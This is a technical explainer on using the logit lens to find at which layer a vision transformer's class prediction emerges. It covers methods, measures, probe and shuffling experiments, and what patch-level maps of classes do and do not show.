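# The logit lens on vision transformers: when class identity emerges across layers

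## How to apply the logit lens to an image classifier

The logit lens is a method for inspecting a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models and many image classifiers. A transformer processes its input in a series of layers, then uses an output map to turn the final layer's result into one score, or logit, for each possible answer. The logit lens applies the same output map after an earlier layer, such as layer 3, to show what answer the model would give if it stopped there. In an image classifier the answers are object classes, so one can give the model a picture of a cat and see at which layer "cat" first gets the highest score. The method requires no training and takes little more computation than running the model once.

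The logit lens comes from work on language models. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *interpreting GPT* (2020), tried it on GPT-2, a text model whose possible answers are the 50,257 entries of a vocabulary. In October 2023, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig applied the idea to image classifiers in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*. They called it projection onto the class embedding space, but Roig's group now describes the work as an extension of the logit lens on Goethe University Frankfurt's *mechanistic interpretability* page. Sonia Joseph's *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems* (2024), a blog post written in collaboration with Neel Nanda, followed on 13 March and introduced Prisma, a software library for this kind of research. The citation entry for Joseph's code repository,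 *ViT Prisma*, gives the year as 2023, so "Joseph 2023" means the software and "Joseph and Nanda 2024" means the post, which contains the image readings.

### The parts of a vision transformer

A vision transformer (ViT) first cuts the image into square patches. With patches of 32 × 32 pixels, a 224 × 224 image gives a 7 × 7 grid of 49 patches. Each patch has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. A learned linear map turns those numbers into a vector of fixed length (768 in the common "Base" size). The model then adds a second vector that encodes the patch's position, and the sum is called a patch token.

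The model places a class token, usually written CLS, before the 49 patch tokens, for a total of 50. With 16-pixel patches, the total would be 197. The class token's starting vector is the same for every image, so all the information it later holds about the image must come from the patch tokens.

The tokens then pass through the layers, 12 of them in the Base size and 24 in the Large. Each layer (many papers say "block") consists of an attention sublayer, through which every token can take in information from every other token, and an MLP sublayer, a small network that works on each token separately. Neither one replaces a token's vector. Each computes an update, and the model adds the update to what was already there:

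x′_l = x_{l−1} + Attention(x_{l−1})

x_l = x′_l + MLP(x′_l)

(Each sublayer also normalises its input first, which these lines leave out.) The running sum at a token's position is the residual stream. It has 768 numbers at every layer. The lens depends on this constant length because it applies the output map built for the final state to earlier states.

After the last layer, a final normalisation puts the vector on a standard scale, and the classification head computes the class scores. The head is a matrix with one row per class, or 1,000 rows for the ImageNet dataset. A class's score is the dot product of its row with the normalised vector, plus a constant called the bias. An ordinary ViT classifier passes only the class token to the head and discards the last layer's patch tokens.

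### Taking a reading

The procedure has five steps.

1. Run the image through the model once and store the residual stream at every layer.
2. Choose a layer l and a token, and take that token's vector, x_l.
3. Apply the model's final normalisation to it. This is the one that sits after the last layer, with its trained parameters, and not one of those inside layer l.
4. Multiply by the head's matrix and add the bias.
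5. Sort the 1,000 scores and read the ranking.

In one line:

logits_l = W·LN(x_l) + b

W is the head's matrix, b its bias and LN the final normalisation. *Dual PatchNorm* (2023) describes the normalisation used in ViTs, which subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation σ, then multiplies each entry by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, which doesn't change the order of the classes. Zhenyu Wang's *LogitLens4LLMs* (2025), a toolkit for language models, uses the same recipe, except that the matrix has a row for each vocabulary entry.

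A 12-layer model with 50 tokens gives 650 readings per image, counting the state before the first layer, and two of them are useful checks. The class token after the last layer must reproduce the model's output exactly. If it doesn't, there is a bug, and the normalisation is the first place to look. The class token before the first layer is identical for every image, so its reading must be too, and whichever class ranks highest there is an artefact.

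A toy example shows the arithmetic. The numbers are invented, the vectors have two entries instead of 768, and there is no bias. The example also skips normalisation, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would turn any two-entry vector with unequal entries into (1, −1) or (−1, 1). The head has three rows: cat (2, 0), dog (1.5, 1.5) and toilet (0, 2).

| State of the token | cat | dog | toilet | Leader and its probability |
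|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier layer, (1, 0.6) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | dog, 0.51 |
| Later layer, (2, 0.5) | 4.0 | 3.75 | 1.0 | cat, 0.55 |

The lens ranks "dog" first at the earlier layer and "cat" first at the later one. The layers in between added (1, −0.1) to the residual stream. Applying the head to this update alone gives +2.0 for cat, +1.35 for dog and −0.2 for toilet, which are the differences between the two rows. The score for "dog" rose by more than half, but the score for "cat" rose more. A ranking alone doesn't show this, which is a reason to keep the logits as well.

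### Why intermediate states are readable, and why they might not be

The logit lens may not give sensible results. Training fits the classification head only to the class token after the last layer, but the lens applies the head to vectors from elsewhere in the network.

In 2020, nostalgebraist gave two reasons to expect sensible readings from intermediate layers anyway. First, each layer adds to the residual stream, so leaving most of the vector unchanged is easiest, and this tends to keep successive states in the same coordinates. Second, training commonly uses weight decay, which penalises the squares of the weights. One change of size 1 has a penalty of 1, while four changes of size ¼ have a total penalty of 4 × 1/16 = ¼. So training favours many small steps towards the answer over one large step at the end.

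These are only tendencies, and the same post gives a counterexample. A layer could rotate the whole vector, and a later layer could account for the rotation. The model's output would be the same and no information would be lost, but the head would produce meaningless scores for the states in between. In the toy example, a quarter turn sends the later state (2, 0.5) to (−0.5, 2), which scores −1 for cat, 2.25 for dog and 4 for toilet. The lens would confidently predict "toilet" at that point, even though the model's final answer is "cat".

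Something milder than a full rotation may well happen in real ViTs. When a commenter on the 2024 post noted the poor early-layer readings, Joseph replied that the layers might not have aligned basis vectors, and that the readings "currently may be misleading" until someone checked them with a tuned lens. A tuned lens is a version of the logit lens that learns a linear correction for each layer. So when a reading fails, the class may be absent from the state, or it may be there in coordinates that the head can't use.

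Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) proved in *The Explainability Illusion* that a transformer can classify well without readable patch tokens. They constructed a toy transformer with a single attention layer and a task whose optimal classifier they could write down exactly. Infinitely many settings of its weights give the same optimal scores at the class token. Under some settings, the patches that show the object score higher for its class than the background patches do, and under others they score lower. The training loss is the same in every case, so it can't explain why patch tokens are readable in some models.

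### Which token, which point, which head

Papers that all say "logit lens" can differ in several ways that affect the result.

The first step is to choose which tokens to read. The class token is the conservative choice because the classification head was built to read it. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (2024) reads only the class token for this reason. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (Gao, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) also reads only the class token, recording the earliest layer at which the correct class ranks first. Vilas and colleagues (2023) read both class and patch tokens. Joseph (2024) treated every patch "like the CLS token", which yields a class for each square of the image.

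In an ordinary ViT classifier, the head uses only the class token, so nothing the last layer writes into the patch tokens can affect the loss. The patch tokens that enter that layer can still affect it, because the class token can draw on them through attention. Schaffer and colleagues therefore take their patch readings from these classifiers one layer before the end, although they found that a model's last-layer patches show the same general behaviour. One of the ViT variants that Vilas and colleagues tested instead feeds the head the average of the last layer's patch tokens, so the model's score for a class is, normalisation aside, the average of the patch scores.

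The point within a layer at which the state is read matters less, but it causes confusion. The state after one layer is the state before the next, and "9_pre" in Joseph's plots means the residual stream just before layer 9. That is after nine layers if the software counts from 0, or eight if it counts from 1. One can also read the state between attention and the MLP, or apply the head to a sublayer's update alone, as in the toy example. Applying the head to the update shows what the sublayer contributed directly, but misses the update's effects through later layers. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) cautions that final predictions mix these direct and indirect effects.

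Then there is the final normalisation, on which practice is less uniform than the formula suggests. Written out, the logits are

(1/σ)·W(γ ⊙ (x_l − μ)) + (Wβ + b)

where ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry. The first part depends on the image and the second is the same for all images. Dividing by σ sets the balance between them, and γ decides how much each coordinate counts, so leaving the step out can change which class leads. Schaffer and colleagues always apply it when the model has one. The GPT-2 plots of 2020 used the normalised vector without the learned scale and shift. Vilas and colleagues wrote the projection in 2023 as a bare matrix product, E·x, with neither normalisation nor bias, but they wrote the model's own final prediction in the same way, and a standard ViT does normalise there, so the formula may be shorthand. Joseph's description, that the lens is equivalent to deleting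 all the layers between the chosen one and the head, is compatible with either practice. Small disagreements between papers about the layer at which a class appears could come from this step alone, and anyone who wants to reproduce a number should settle it in the code first.

For models that have no ImageNet head, the experimenter's last choice is which classes to list and how to word the text for each. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions, ends in a projection into a space that images and texts share. Schaffer and colleagues put each patch token through CLIP's own normalisation and projection and compared the result with the text vector for "a photo of a" followed by the class name.

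DINOv2 is further from being a classifier, because its main training uses no labels and its ImageNet head was added later. That head expects two inputs joined together, the class token and the mean of the patch tokens, so Schaffer and colleagues replaced the class token with the patch under study and left the mean unchanged. To check whether this distorted the results, they trained a second set of heads on the class token only. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of that of the official heads, and the share of images in which the object outscored its background changed by at most 5.1 points, so the readings are evidently robust to the choice of head. They still mean something different from readings on a classifier, because a head fitted afterwards to a frozen model is a linear probe. It measures what a new classifier can extract from DINOv2, which doesn't sort images into the 1,000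 classes by itself.

### Software

The only special tool this requires is a way to store intermediate vectors. Vilas and colleagues took their models from timm, a public collection of pretrained image networks, and Schaffer and colleagues have released code that computes their patch scores for any ViT in timm. Prisma made such readings routine. Joseph based it largely on TransformerLens, Nanda's library for language models. A function in that library's *ActivationCache.py* returns the accumulated residual stream at each layer, ready for the output map.

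When the Prisma library launched in March 2024, it supported the plain ViTs in timm, a small version of CLIP, a video transformer and a few tiny models trained for practice. It included a notebook called Emoji Logit Lens, which shows the top class for each patch as an emoji over the image. By mid-2025, Prisma supported more than 75 vision and video transformers. It had also added tools for tracing circuits and more than 80 ready-made sparse autoencoders for CLIP and DINO. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break a model's internal states into simpler components.

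## Finding the layer at which the class appears

In March 2024, Joseph applied the logit lens at successive layers to a photograph of a cat sitting in a toilet. The highest-scoring class was a dog just before block 9 and a cat just before block 10. If Prisma counts from 0, as TransformerLens does, and the model has the usual 12 layers, the correct class took the lead with two layers remaining. The post doesn't specify which token this plot uses, but it is probably the class token, since a separate plot later shows the patches layer by layer.

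The same 2024 post also applied the head to each layer's update alone, a technique called direct logit attribution. With this method, the scores for tabby cat and collie diverged from the score for banana at layer 8. The two results seem to come from different images, one each, and Joseph called the findings preliminary, so they don't establish that the model separates animals from fruit at layer 8 and then cats from dogs by layer 10. The post lists as an open problem whether some classes appear earlier than others.

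Vilas and colleagues had reported in 2023 that tokens align more and more with the correct class "from early stages of the model", which sounds quite different. They tested seven ViT variants on five validation images per class, so the result does not rest on a single image. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the studies measured.

### Five measures of emergence

Write y for the correct class and top(l) for the class that scores highest after layer l.

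- Top-1 accuracy at layer l is the share of images for which top(l) = y.
- Correct-class probability is the softmax probability of y at layer l, usually averaged over images.
- The first correct layer is the smallest l for which top(l) = y.
- The saturation layer is the smallest l from which top(l) stays the same through to the output, whether or not that answer is right.
- The class identifiability score is r = 1 − rank/|C|, where rank is the number of classes that score above y and |C| is the number of classes in all.

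The table follows a cat photograph through an invented six-layer classifier with 1,000 classes.

| After layer | Top class | Classes above "cat" | r | Probability of "cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bagel | 400 | 0.600 | 0.0005 |
| 2 | toilet | 50 | 0.950 | 0.003 |
| 3 | cat | 0 | 1.000 | 0.04 |
| 4 | dog | 1 | 0.999 | 0.30 |
| 5 | cat | 0 | 1.000 | 0.55 |
| 6 | cat | 0 | 1.000 | 0.90 |

For the same model, the first correct layer is 3 and the saturation layer is 5, but a plot of r suggests that the class is nearly in place at layer 2. At that layer, the lens still ranks "toilet" first and gives "cat" a probability of 0.3%.

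The 2023 curves plot the identifiability score, r, which can stay high even when many other classes score above the correct one. A random ordering of the classes gives an average r of about 0.5, against a top-1 accuracy of 0.1%, so r has much less room to rise and does most of its rising early. For Joseph's photograph, r would still be 0.88 just before block 9 even if all of ImageNet's roughly 120 dog breeds outscored the tabby cat. The same model could therefore show both a late switch from dog to cat and an early-rising identifiability curve on the same picture.

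A January 2026 post on the blog of the GitHub user lrast, *Lab Note*, plotted both measures for the class token of one ViT-B/16 from Google. At layer 5 the accuracy was around 10% and the identifiability about 95%. An average r of 0.95 means that 50 classes rank above the right one on average, but a few images with very poor ranks can skew this figure. The average would also be 50 if nine images in ten had 10 classes above the right one and the tenth had 410. The right class may therefore rank higher for a typical image than the average suggests, without ranking first. By layer 5 the right class already outscores most of the wrong ones, but the ranking among the few that remain is not settled until late in the network.

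### What the head can read and what a probe can decode

When used with the lens, all five measures depend on the final classification head. A poor score at an early layer may therefore reflect mismatched coordinates, as Joseph suspected, rather than missing class information.

A linear probe helps to tell these apart, because training fits it to the coordinates of its own layer. *Lab Note* trained a probe on the class token at each layer, using a subset of ImageNet's training images, and tested it on validation images. In the ViT-B/16, these probes differed substantially from the final head applied at the same layers. The post concludes that the class token's representation of the label changes across layers.

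This supports Joseph's suspicion and means the lens understates what the early states hold. But a difference in coordinates may not explain the whole gap. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may pick up features that predict the class well enough, such as fur texture or a green background, before the network has turned them into anything like a representation of "cat".

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers*, offers a reason why the head succeeds only in late layers. The study measured neural collapse, a pattern common in trained classifiers in which the final vectors of images from one class cluster around their average, the class averages spread out evenly, and the rows of the head line up with those averages. In a 12-layer ViT-Base, these changes happened abruptly in the last few layers. A lens score is the dot product of a layer's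 state with a row of the head, so it makes sense that the right class reliably scores highest only once the states and rows are aligned.

Probes on the class token did well before that point. At layer 8 of ViT-Base their accuracy was 60.4%, while at layer 8 of the 24-layer ViT-Large it was only 28.9%. By Krishna Kumar's reckoning ViT-Large needed about 18 layers to reach a comparable stage. A layer number is therefore hard to interpret without the depth of the model. (The absolute accuracies need some caution. ViT-Base gained only 34.1 points between its first layer and its last, so unless accuracy fell after layer 8, the first-layer probe was right more than a quarter of the time. That is surprisingly high for a choice among 1,000 classes.)

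### Whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can decode information that has no effect on the model's answer. Testing for an effect requires changing the hidden state and measuring how the output changes.

*Lab Note* did this by shuffling class tokens between images. The experiment runs a random batch of 128 images up to a chosen layer, then randomly reassigns the class tokens within the batch. Each image keeps its own patch tokens but almost always gets a class token from another image, usually of a different class. The remaining layers then run as normal. If they depend on the label information in the class token, accuracy should collapse.

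In all five models tested, probe accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer, but shuffling did not reduce the models' own accuracy until the last layers. The models produce their final answers in different ways, which affects what shuffling can show.

| Model | Tokens behind the final answer | Effect of shuffling class tokens |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Class token | None until the last layers, then a fall to chance |
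| BEiT, pretrained to fill in masked patches | Class token | The same |
| DeiT, trained with a convolutional network as teacher | Class token and an extra "distillation" token, averaged | Falls to chance at the end only with the distillation readout off |
| DINOv2 | Class token joined to the average patch token | Falls to chance at the end only with the patch average off |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Average patch token alone | Little at any layer |

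CLIP is the exception because the version in this experiment never passes the class token to the classifier. Shuffling the class tokens could change the output only if information from them reached the patch tokens through attention, and evidently little relevant information does. Yet a probe on CLIP's last class token did better than the model's own readout from the patches, so the label was available in a token that had almost no effect on the output.

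The post's full title claims that early information in the class token "is not used", which goes slightly beyond the experiment. Shuffling leaves the patch tokens intact, so later attention sublayers can still write the correct class into the shuffled class token. The result therefore shows that the early information is replaceable, but an undisturbed model might still use it. On the other hand, a shuffled token lacks the right label and also carries evidence for a wrong one, which the later layers must outweigh for accuracy to hold up.

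Two other findings make it more plausible that most of the early processing of class information happens in the patch tokens. When Vilas and colleagues cut the attention between the patch tokens and the class token in 2023, the patches' own class readings at the end of the network didn't change. *Lab Note* also cites a 2025 study by Huang and Chang of ViTs that count objects. Probes could decode the count from the class token in the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in late layers.

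Joseph's cat-and-dog experiment from March 2024 also suggests that the class appears at the end of the network. It used activation patching, which overwrites one internal vector during a run and measures the effect on the output. Overwriting what a single attention head (layer 11, head 4) passed to the class token switched the model's answer from tabby cat to Border collie. This head gathers information from the patches that show the cat's ears and face. Layers are numbered from 0, so layer 11 is the last layer of a 12-layer model, where the class token also matters in the shuffling experiments.

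This result supports only limited conclusions. The picture apparently contained both animals, so the two classes may have had such close scores that a small change could reverse their order. Joseph left open whether the same head determines the predicted class in other pictures of a cat and a dog, and the rest of the circuit was still unmapped.

Vilas and colleagues had another reason to distrust probes. In their 2023 experiment, they trained a probe for every token position and layer of a ViT-B/32, with ten examples per class, and scored each patch by how highly its probe ranked the correct class. They then deleted patches in order of score and measured the model's accuracy. If the scores reflected importance, deleting the high-scoring patches first should have reduced accuracy most. But the scores didn't significantly predict which patches mattered, even though at some inner layers the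 probes identified the class more accurately than the lens did.

For comparison, they ranked patches by a gradient that measures how much the class token's lens reading would improve if the token attended more to a given patch. With that ranking, they could delete up to 60% of the patches without losing accuracy. This is good evidence that being able to decode the class from a patch is a poor guide to whether the model uses that patch. It is weaker evidence that the lens is better than the probe, because the gradient is not a plain lens score and also reflects how the class token attends to the patches, which the probe scores did not.

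### Which sublayers write the class

The lens can also show where in a layer the class comes from. In 2023 Vilas and colleagues compared each sublayer's input with its output and counted the tokens for which the correct class scored higher in the output. Attention sublayers were above chance during at least part of the network in every variant. The effect was generally larger for the class token, which gets information about the picture only through attention. MLP sublayers peaked around the second-to-last layer and were otherwise below chance.

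They then compared the residual stream's top class after each layer with the top classes of the attention update, the MLP update, and the residual stream before that layer. In early layers it usually matched none of the three, so the top class came from combining them. In later layers it matched the updates more often. Agreement with the MLP update was highest in layer 11 of 12, and agreement with the attention update was highest in layer 12.

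The architecture explains this order. The class token last takes in information from the patches in the attention sublayer of layer 12, so layer 11 is the last layer where an MLP can write "cat" into the patch tokens and still affect the class token. The variant that classifies from the average of the patches doesn't have this limit, and its MLP had the most influence in the last layer. Joseph's layer-11 head (layer 12 in this numbering) fits the pattern, as it carries cat features from the patches to the class token in the last attention sublayer.

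Analyzing the weights gives similar results. Each hidden unit of an MLP has a key, which is a pattern it detects in a token, and a value, which is a vector it adds to the token in proportion to how well the token matches the key. Applying the classification head to a unit's value shows which classes the unit promotes, without running an image through the model. In the deeper layers of the 2023 models, MLP values resembled rows of the head more closely than attention values did. Attention promoted classes more weakly but in more tokens. Vilas and colleagues also ran images through the models and checked whether any of the five most active units for each token promoted the correct class. In the second-to-last MLP, this happened significantly more often for images that the model classified correctly, in every variant except the one that averages its patches.

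Mismatched coordinates are a problem here too. These measures leave out early updates that the final head can't decode, so the late peaks show where the class representation takes its final form but may not reflect some of the earlier updates that contribute to it.

### Comparing models and predicting errors

In June 2026, Gao and colleagues used two measures of emergence to study how training on corrupted images changes a ViT-B/16. They fine-tuned separate copies on 10,000 images with Gaussian blur or Gaussian noise, at three strengths each, and tested them on 1,000 new images. The original model classified 64.9% of blurred images correctly, while the copy trained on the strongest blur classified 75.3% correctly. Neither kind of training helped much with the other kind of corruption.

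The average probability of the correct class was about the same for all the copies in early layers. Somewhere in the middle-to-late layers, it became higher for the copies trained on the strongest corruption. These copies also first predicted the correct class at an earlier layer than the original did, and this difference was clearer for blur than for noise.

For the second comparison, Gao and colleagues left out images on which the right class never ranks first, because these have no first correct layer. The fine-tuned copies get more images right, so each average probably covers a somewhat different set. If the extra images are harder, and harder images resolve later, this would make the reported result conservative. That is a guess, but averaging only over images that both models get right would settle it. The measure also counts a layer at which the right class leads briefly and then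 loses the lead, like layer 3 in the invented example. If fine-tuning adjusted the classification head along with the layers, part of the shift could come from the head working better on middle layers.

The size of their improvement again depends on the measure. The original model ranked the right class among its top ten for 90.3% of the blurred images, and the best copy did so for 95.4%. This gain of about 5 points compares with more than 10 for top-1 accuracy, so much of the improvement came from moving the right class from near the top to first place. In a model with 1,000 classes, a move from tenth place to first raises r by only 0.009, which would barely change an identifiability curve.

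The saturation layer has a practical attraction that the first correct layer lacks, since one can compute it without knowing the right answer. Beigelman and Freiman (2026), in *LogitDynamics*, used a close relative of it to predict when a ViT-Large is wrong. They trained a small linear head on the class token at each layer, so their readings are probe readings and not the logit lens. From the last L layers and the model's own output they recorded the scores of the predicted class and its main rivals, plus seven statistics on how stable the ranking was. One of these is commitment depth,

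(ℓ* − 1)/L

where ℓ* is the first of the L + 1 positions from which the top class stays the same to the end. A value of 0 means the answer was settled throughout the window, and 1 means it changed at the very last step.

A linear classifier then predicted errors from all these numbers. Beigelman and Freiman scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve. Random guessing would score roughly the model's error rate, or 0.20 for ImageNet. Their method reached 0.646, against 0.610 for the best competitor, which used only the top scores from the final layer. The method also led on CIFAR-100 (0.443 against 0.420) but was slightly behind on the scene dataset Places365 (0.723 against 0.728).

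The path to an answer carries some information about whether the answer is right, beyond what the final scores reveal. The stability statistics contributed little of this information. Adding them lowered the score by 0.011 on average when training and test images came from the same dataset, and raised it by 0.016 when they came from different ones. Beigelman and Freiman tested the seven statistics as a group, so their results don't show how informative an early commitment is by itself.

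## Reading the patches as a map of the image

Most of the results so far concern the class token. Applying the lens to all the patch tokens shows which class scores highest in each part of the image.

Joseph's emoji logit lens of March 2024 passes every patch token through the classification head and draws an emoji for the top class over that patch of the image. In one version, colours from blue to yellow show how high the score is. For the photograph of the cat in the toilet, the last layer's cat patches gave "cat" and its toilet patches gave "toilet". The model is trained to predict only one class per image, so training doesn't require different patches to get different classes. Joseph wrote that the map "basically acts as a segmentation map", meaning that it assigns each part of the image to an object. *Reading Images Like Texts* (2025) adapted the idea to image tokens inside a vision-language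 model, with words instead of emoji.

The lens did less well on other pictures in the 2024 post, giving "abaya", a loose robe, for a group of children and "bagel" for the centre of a green apple. Joseph called "abaya" a biased prediction, perhaps due to the children's ethnicity, and a consequence of having only 1,000 classes. ImageNet has no class for children and hardly any for people, so the head could not have given the right answer. But ImageNet does have a class for Granny Smith apples, so "bagel" looks like an ordinary mistake.

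A small vocabulary distorts the maps in other ways too. The head has no "none of these" option, so even a patch of blank wall gets an object class. The classes also fix the level of detail. Joseph notes that a yellow patch on a goldfinch might represent "yellow", "wing", "goldfinch", "bird" or "animal", but ImageNet has a class for goldfinches and none for "yellow" or "bird". Neighbouring patches can also have different top classes and still look the same, because there are only a few dog emoji for roughly 120 breeds.

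### How closely the map follows the object

Vilas and colleagues had already published results in 2023 that test the segmentation claim. They used images from ImageNet-S, a subset of ImageNet with the object's pixels marked. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, the image's label ranked first for 60.73% of patch tokens. The rate was 71.91% for patches on the object, but still 56.24% for patches in the background.

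If these rates pool the patches of all images, about 29% of the patches were on the object. About two-thirds of the patches that ranked the label first were then in the background. The usual score for an outline is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area it shares with the true mask divided by the area that either one covers. For an outline made of all the patches that ranked the label first, this gives

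IoU = (0.29 × 0.72) / (0.29 + 0.71 × 0.56) ≈ 0.30

Marking the whole image as the object would score 0.29, so the map favours the object but doesn't outline it cleanly. This rough estimate uses only each patch's top class. The class scores may separate object and background better, because they can be higher on the object even when the same class ranks first in every patch.

The 2023 results varied widely between models:

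| Model | Patches that rank the label first | Images with at least one such patch | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 60.73% | 95.58% | 81.71% |
| ViT-B/16 | 67.04% | 97.45% | 85.69% |
| ViT-L/16 | 72.58% | 97.12% | 86.00% |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained with better labels | 78.52% | 95.52% | 86.26% |
| ViT with a module that aligns all tokens with the classes | 79.64% | 96.26% | 84.97% |
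| ViT that classifies from the average patch | 52.09% | 98.53% | 84.13% |
| ViT fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | 90.35% | not given | not given |

The 90.35% comes from a model with only 100 classes, so it is not directly comparable with the others. A high rate also doesn't mean a good map. If every patch ranked the image's label first, the rate would be 100% and the map would show the same emoji 49 times. The only model whose head uses the last layer's patches has the lowest rate. This is possible because the model classifies from the patches' average, which can favour the right class even when many individual patches don't.

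ViT-B/32 classified 81.71% of images correctly, but the right class ranked first in at least one patch for 95.58% of images. These include at least three-quarters of the misclassified images, so the map can contain the correct class even when the model's final prediction is wrong.

### Where the patches get the class

A patch token can't identify the class from its own pixels alone. In a 2023 experiment on ViT-B/32, Vilas and colleagues set the attention between different patches to zero. The share of patches that ranked the image's label first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance for 1,000 classes. Cutting off the class token had no such effect, so the patches depend on information from one another. Some of the drop may be general damage to the network, though, because it wasn't trained to run without attention between patches.

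They also removed patches from the input, after adding the position vectors. Without the background, the share of object patches that ranked the right class first fell from 71.91% to 44.70%. Without the object, the share for background patches fell from 56.24% to 38.68%. Vilas and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of a class includes its usual surroundings, such as grassland for a zebra. However, the remaining patches keep their positions, so the gap still reveals the object's rough location and size, which may help the model a little.

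Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) argue in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* that models use the background as a shortcut. A label for the whole image doesn't require the model to keep class information on the object, and attention lets that information spread anywhere. They compared each patch token with the final class token and checked whether the most similar patch fell inside the object's bounding box. It did in 42.7% of images for a ViT and 68.4% for a ResNet, which uses convolutions instead of attention. This measure differs from the logit lens, but if a patch token closely resembles the class token, the head should rank the classes similarly for both.

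The 42.7% is compatible with the higher rate for object patches in the 2023 experiments. The background usually has more patches, so it can contain the single best match even if its patches match less well on average.

Shi and colleagues then masked parts of the input image. Masking the half of the patches most similar to the class token barely affected accuracy, while masking the least similar patches reduced it sharply. The model could evidently do without the pixels under many of the patches that best matched its answer, so a patch that the logit lens confidently labels "cat" is weak evidence that the model relied on that part of the image.

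### Patches that serve as registers

Some background patches that hold information about the whole image have unusually long vectors. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found that about 2% of the patch tokens in a large DINOv2 model had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These high-norm tokens mostly appeared in uniform areas, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

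Linear probes in the same 2023 study showed that these tokens held less local information than ordinary patch tokens. Probes recovered the patch's position 22.8% of the time, against 41.7% for ordinary patches. But the high-norm tokens held more information about the image as a whole. From one such token, a probe identified the type of aircraft in a picture with 79.1% accuracy, against 17.1% from an ordinary patch token. On ImageNet the difference was much smaller, at 69.0% against 65.8%. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the model reuses uninformative patches as storage. When they trained models with a few extra tokens for this purpose, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

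Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, traced the effect in a CLIP model to fewer than ten MLP neurons. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a position of their choice and set its activation to zero everywhere else. This moved the high-norm vectors to other patches, or to an extra token outside the image, without retraining. Switching the neurons off reduced the model's ImageNet accuracy by about 20%, so the model needs this storage somewhere.

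These tokens could mislead someone using the lens, because the final normalisation rescales every vector and hides their unusual length. The lens could label a register patch on a blank wall "cat", making it look the same as a patch that shows a cat. Measuring each vector's length before normalisation reveals the difference. Small models need this check too. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) reports high-norm patches in small versions of CLIP and of DeiT3, a classifier trained on labels, though not in every small model. It also reports patches that attracted unusually strong attention without having long vectors, so an attention map can't replace measuring length.

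However, register patches can't account for most of the class readings in the background. They made up about 2% of patches in the 2023 DINOv2 model, while the label ranked first in more than half of the background patches in ViT-B/32. Shi and colleagues also found that adding registers to their ViT removed the high-norm tokens, but the best match was on the object in only 41.5% of images, slightly below the original 42.7%.

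Joseph's 2024 list of open problems includes adding registers to see how the emoji map changes. These results suggest that registers might remove a few odd squares but leave the class widespread in the background. The cleaner map could be harder to interpret. *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features* (2025) points out that with registers, the class token may get its information from them instead of from the patches.

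### What a patch holds and what it contributes

The emoji lens shows what a patch token holds, whether or not the class token uses it. Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, measured what each patch contributes to the answer. In CLIP's image model, each attention head adds a weighted sum of the tokens to the class token, so one can split the total by patch. Leaving out normalisation, the contribution of patch i is

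c_i = Σ_l Σ_h P · α_i^{l,h} · W^{l,h} · z_i^{l−1}

Here z_i^{l−1} is the patch's state before layer l, and α is the attention weight from the class token to the patch in head h. W is the matrix the head applies to the state, and P is CLIP's final projection. The dot product of c_i with the text vector for "An image of a cat" gives the patch's contribution to the match with that caption. The sum leaves out what the MLPs add directly to the class token, but this matters little, since replacing all of these contributions with their averages lowered accuracy by only one to three percentage points in the 2023 tests.

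In 2023, Gandelsman and colleagues turned these scores into outlines for 4,276 ImageNet images with known masks, reaching a mean IoU of 54.50%, compared with 47.47% for the best earlier method they tested. Joseph presented the emoji maps as extending this finding to ordinary ViTs, but the two methods measure different things. A patch with a high score for "cat" appears on the emoji map even if the class token does not attend to it, in which case its direct contribution would be zero.

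The decomposition leaves out indirect effects, such as information that one patch passes to another before it reaches the class token. Most of the direct contributions arise in the late layers, and by then a patch token also contains information from other parts of the image. A large contribution from one patch may therefore depend on pixels elsewhere.

### Checking a map

One good way to check the map is to score it against segmentation masks. Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024) did this in *LookHere* for several versions of ViT-B/16 that encoded patch positions differently. The LookHere method restricts eight of the twelve attention heads in each layer to a fixed field of view, such as the patches to the right of the current one. On ImageNet-S, its patch maps beat those of the strongest rival, 2D-RoPE, by at least 22% in mean IoU. The best LookHere model was only about one percentage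 point more accurate as a classifier (81.31% against 80.38%), so two models can classify about equally well and have very different maps.

Fuller and colleagues suggest that attention heads without such limits become too similar in the deeper layers, which detaches the patch tokens from their places in the image. In their 2024 comparison, models with other position encodings separated object patches from background patches only after much longer training. Shi and colleagues also found that limiting attention to small windows in every layer of a ViT-Small raised the share of images with the best match on the object from 50.1% to 59.8%. But accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, a drop that LookHere avoided.

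Images with several objects are also useful tests, because in a picture of only a cat, a "cat" reading may come from the patch itself or from class information that has spread across the image. In Fuller and colleagues' 2024 example, an officer's rifle, vest, helmet and holster each got the right label. Joseph's image of a cat in a toilet is a similar case, but a few well-chosen pictures can't show how often this works.

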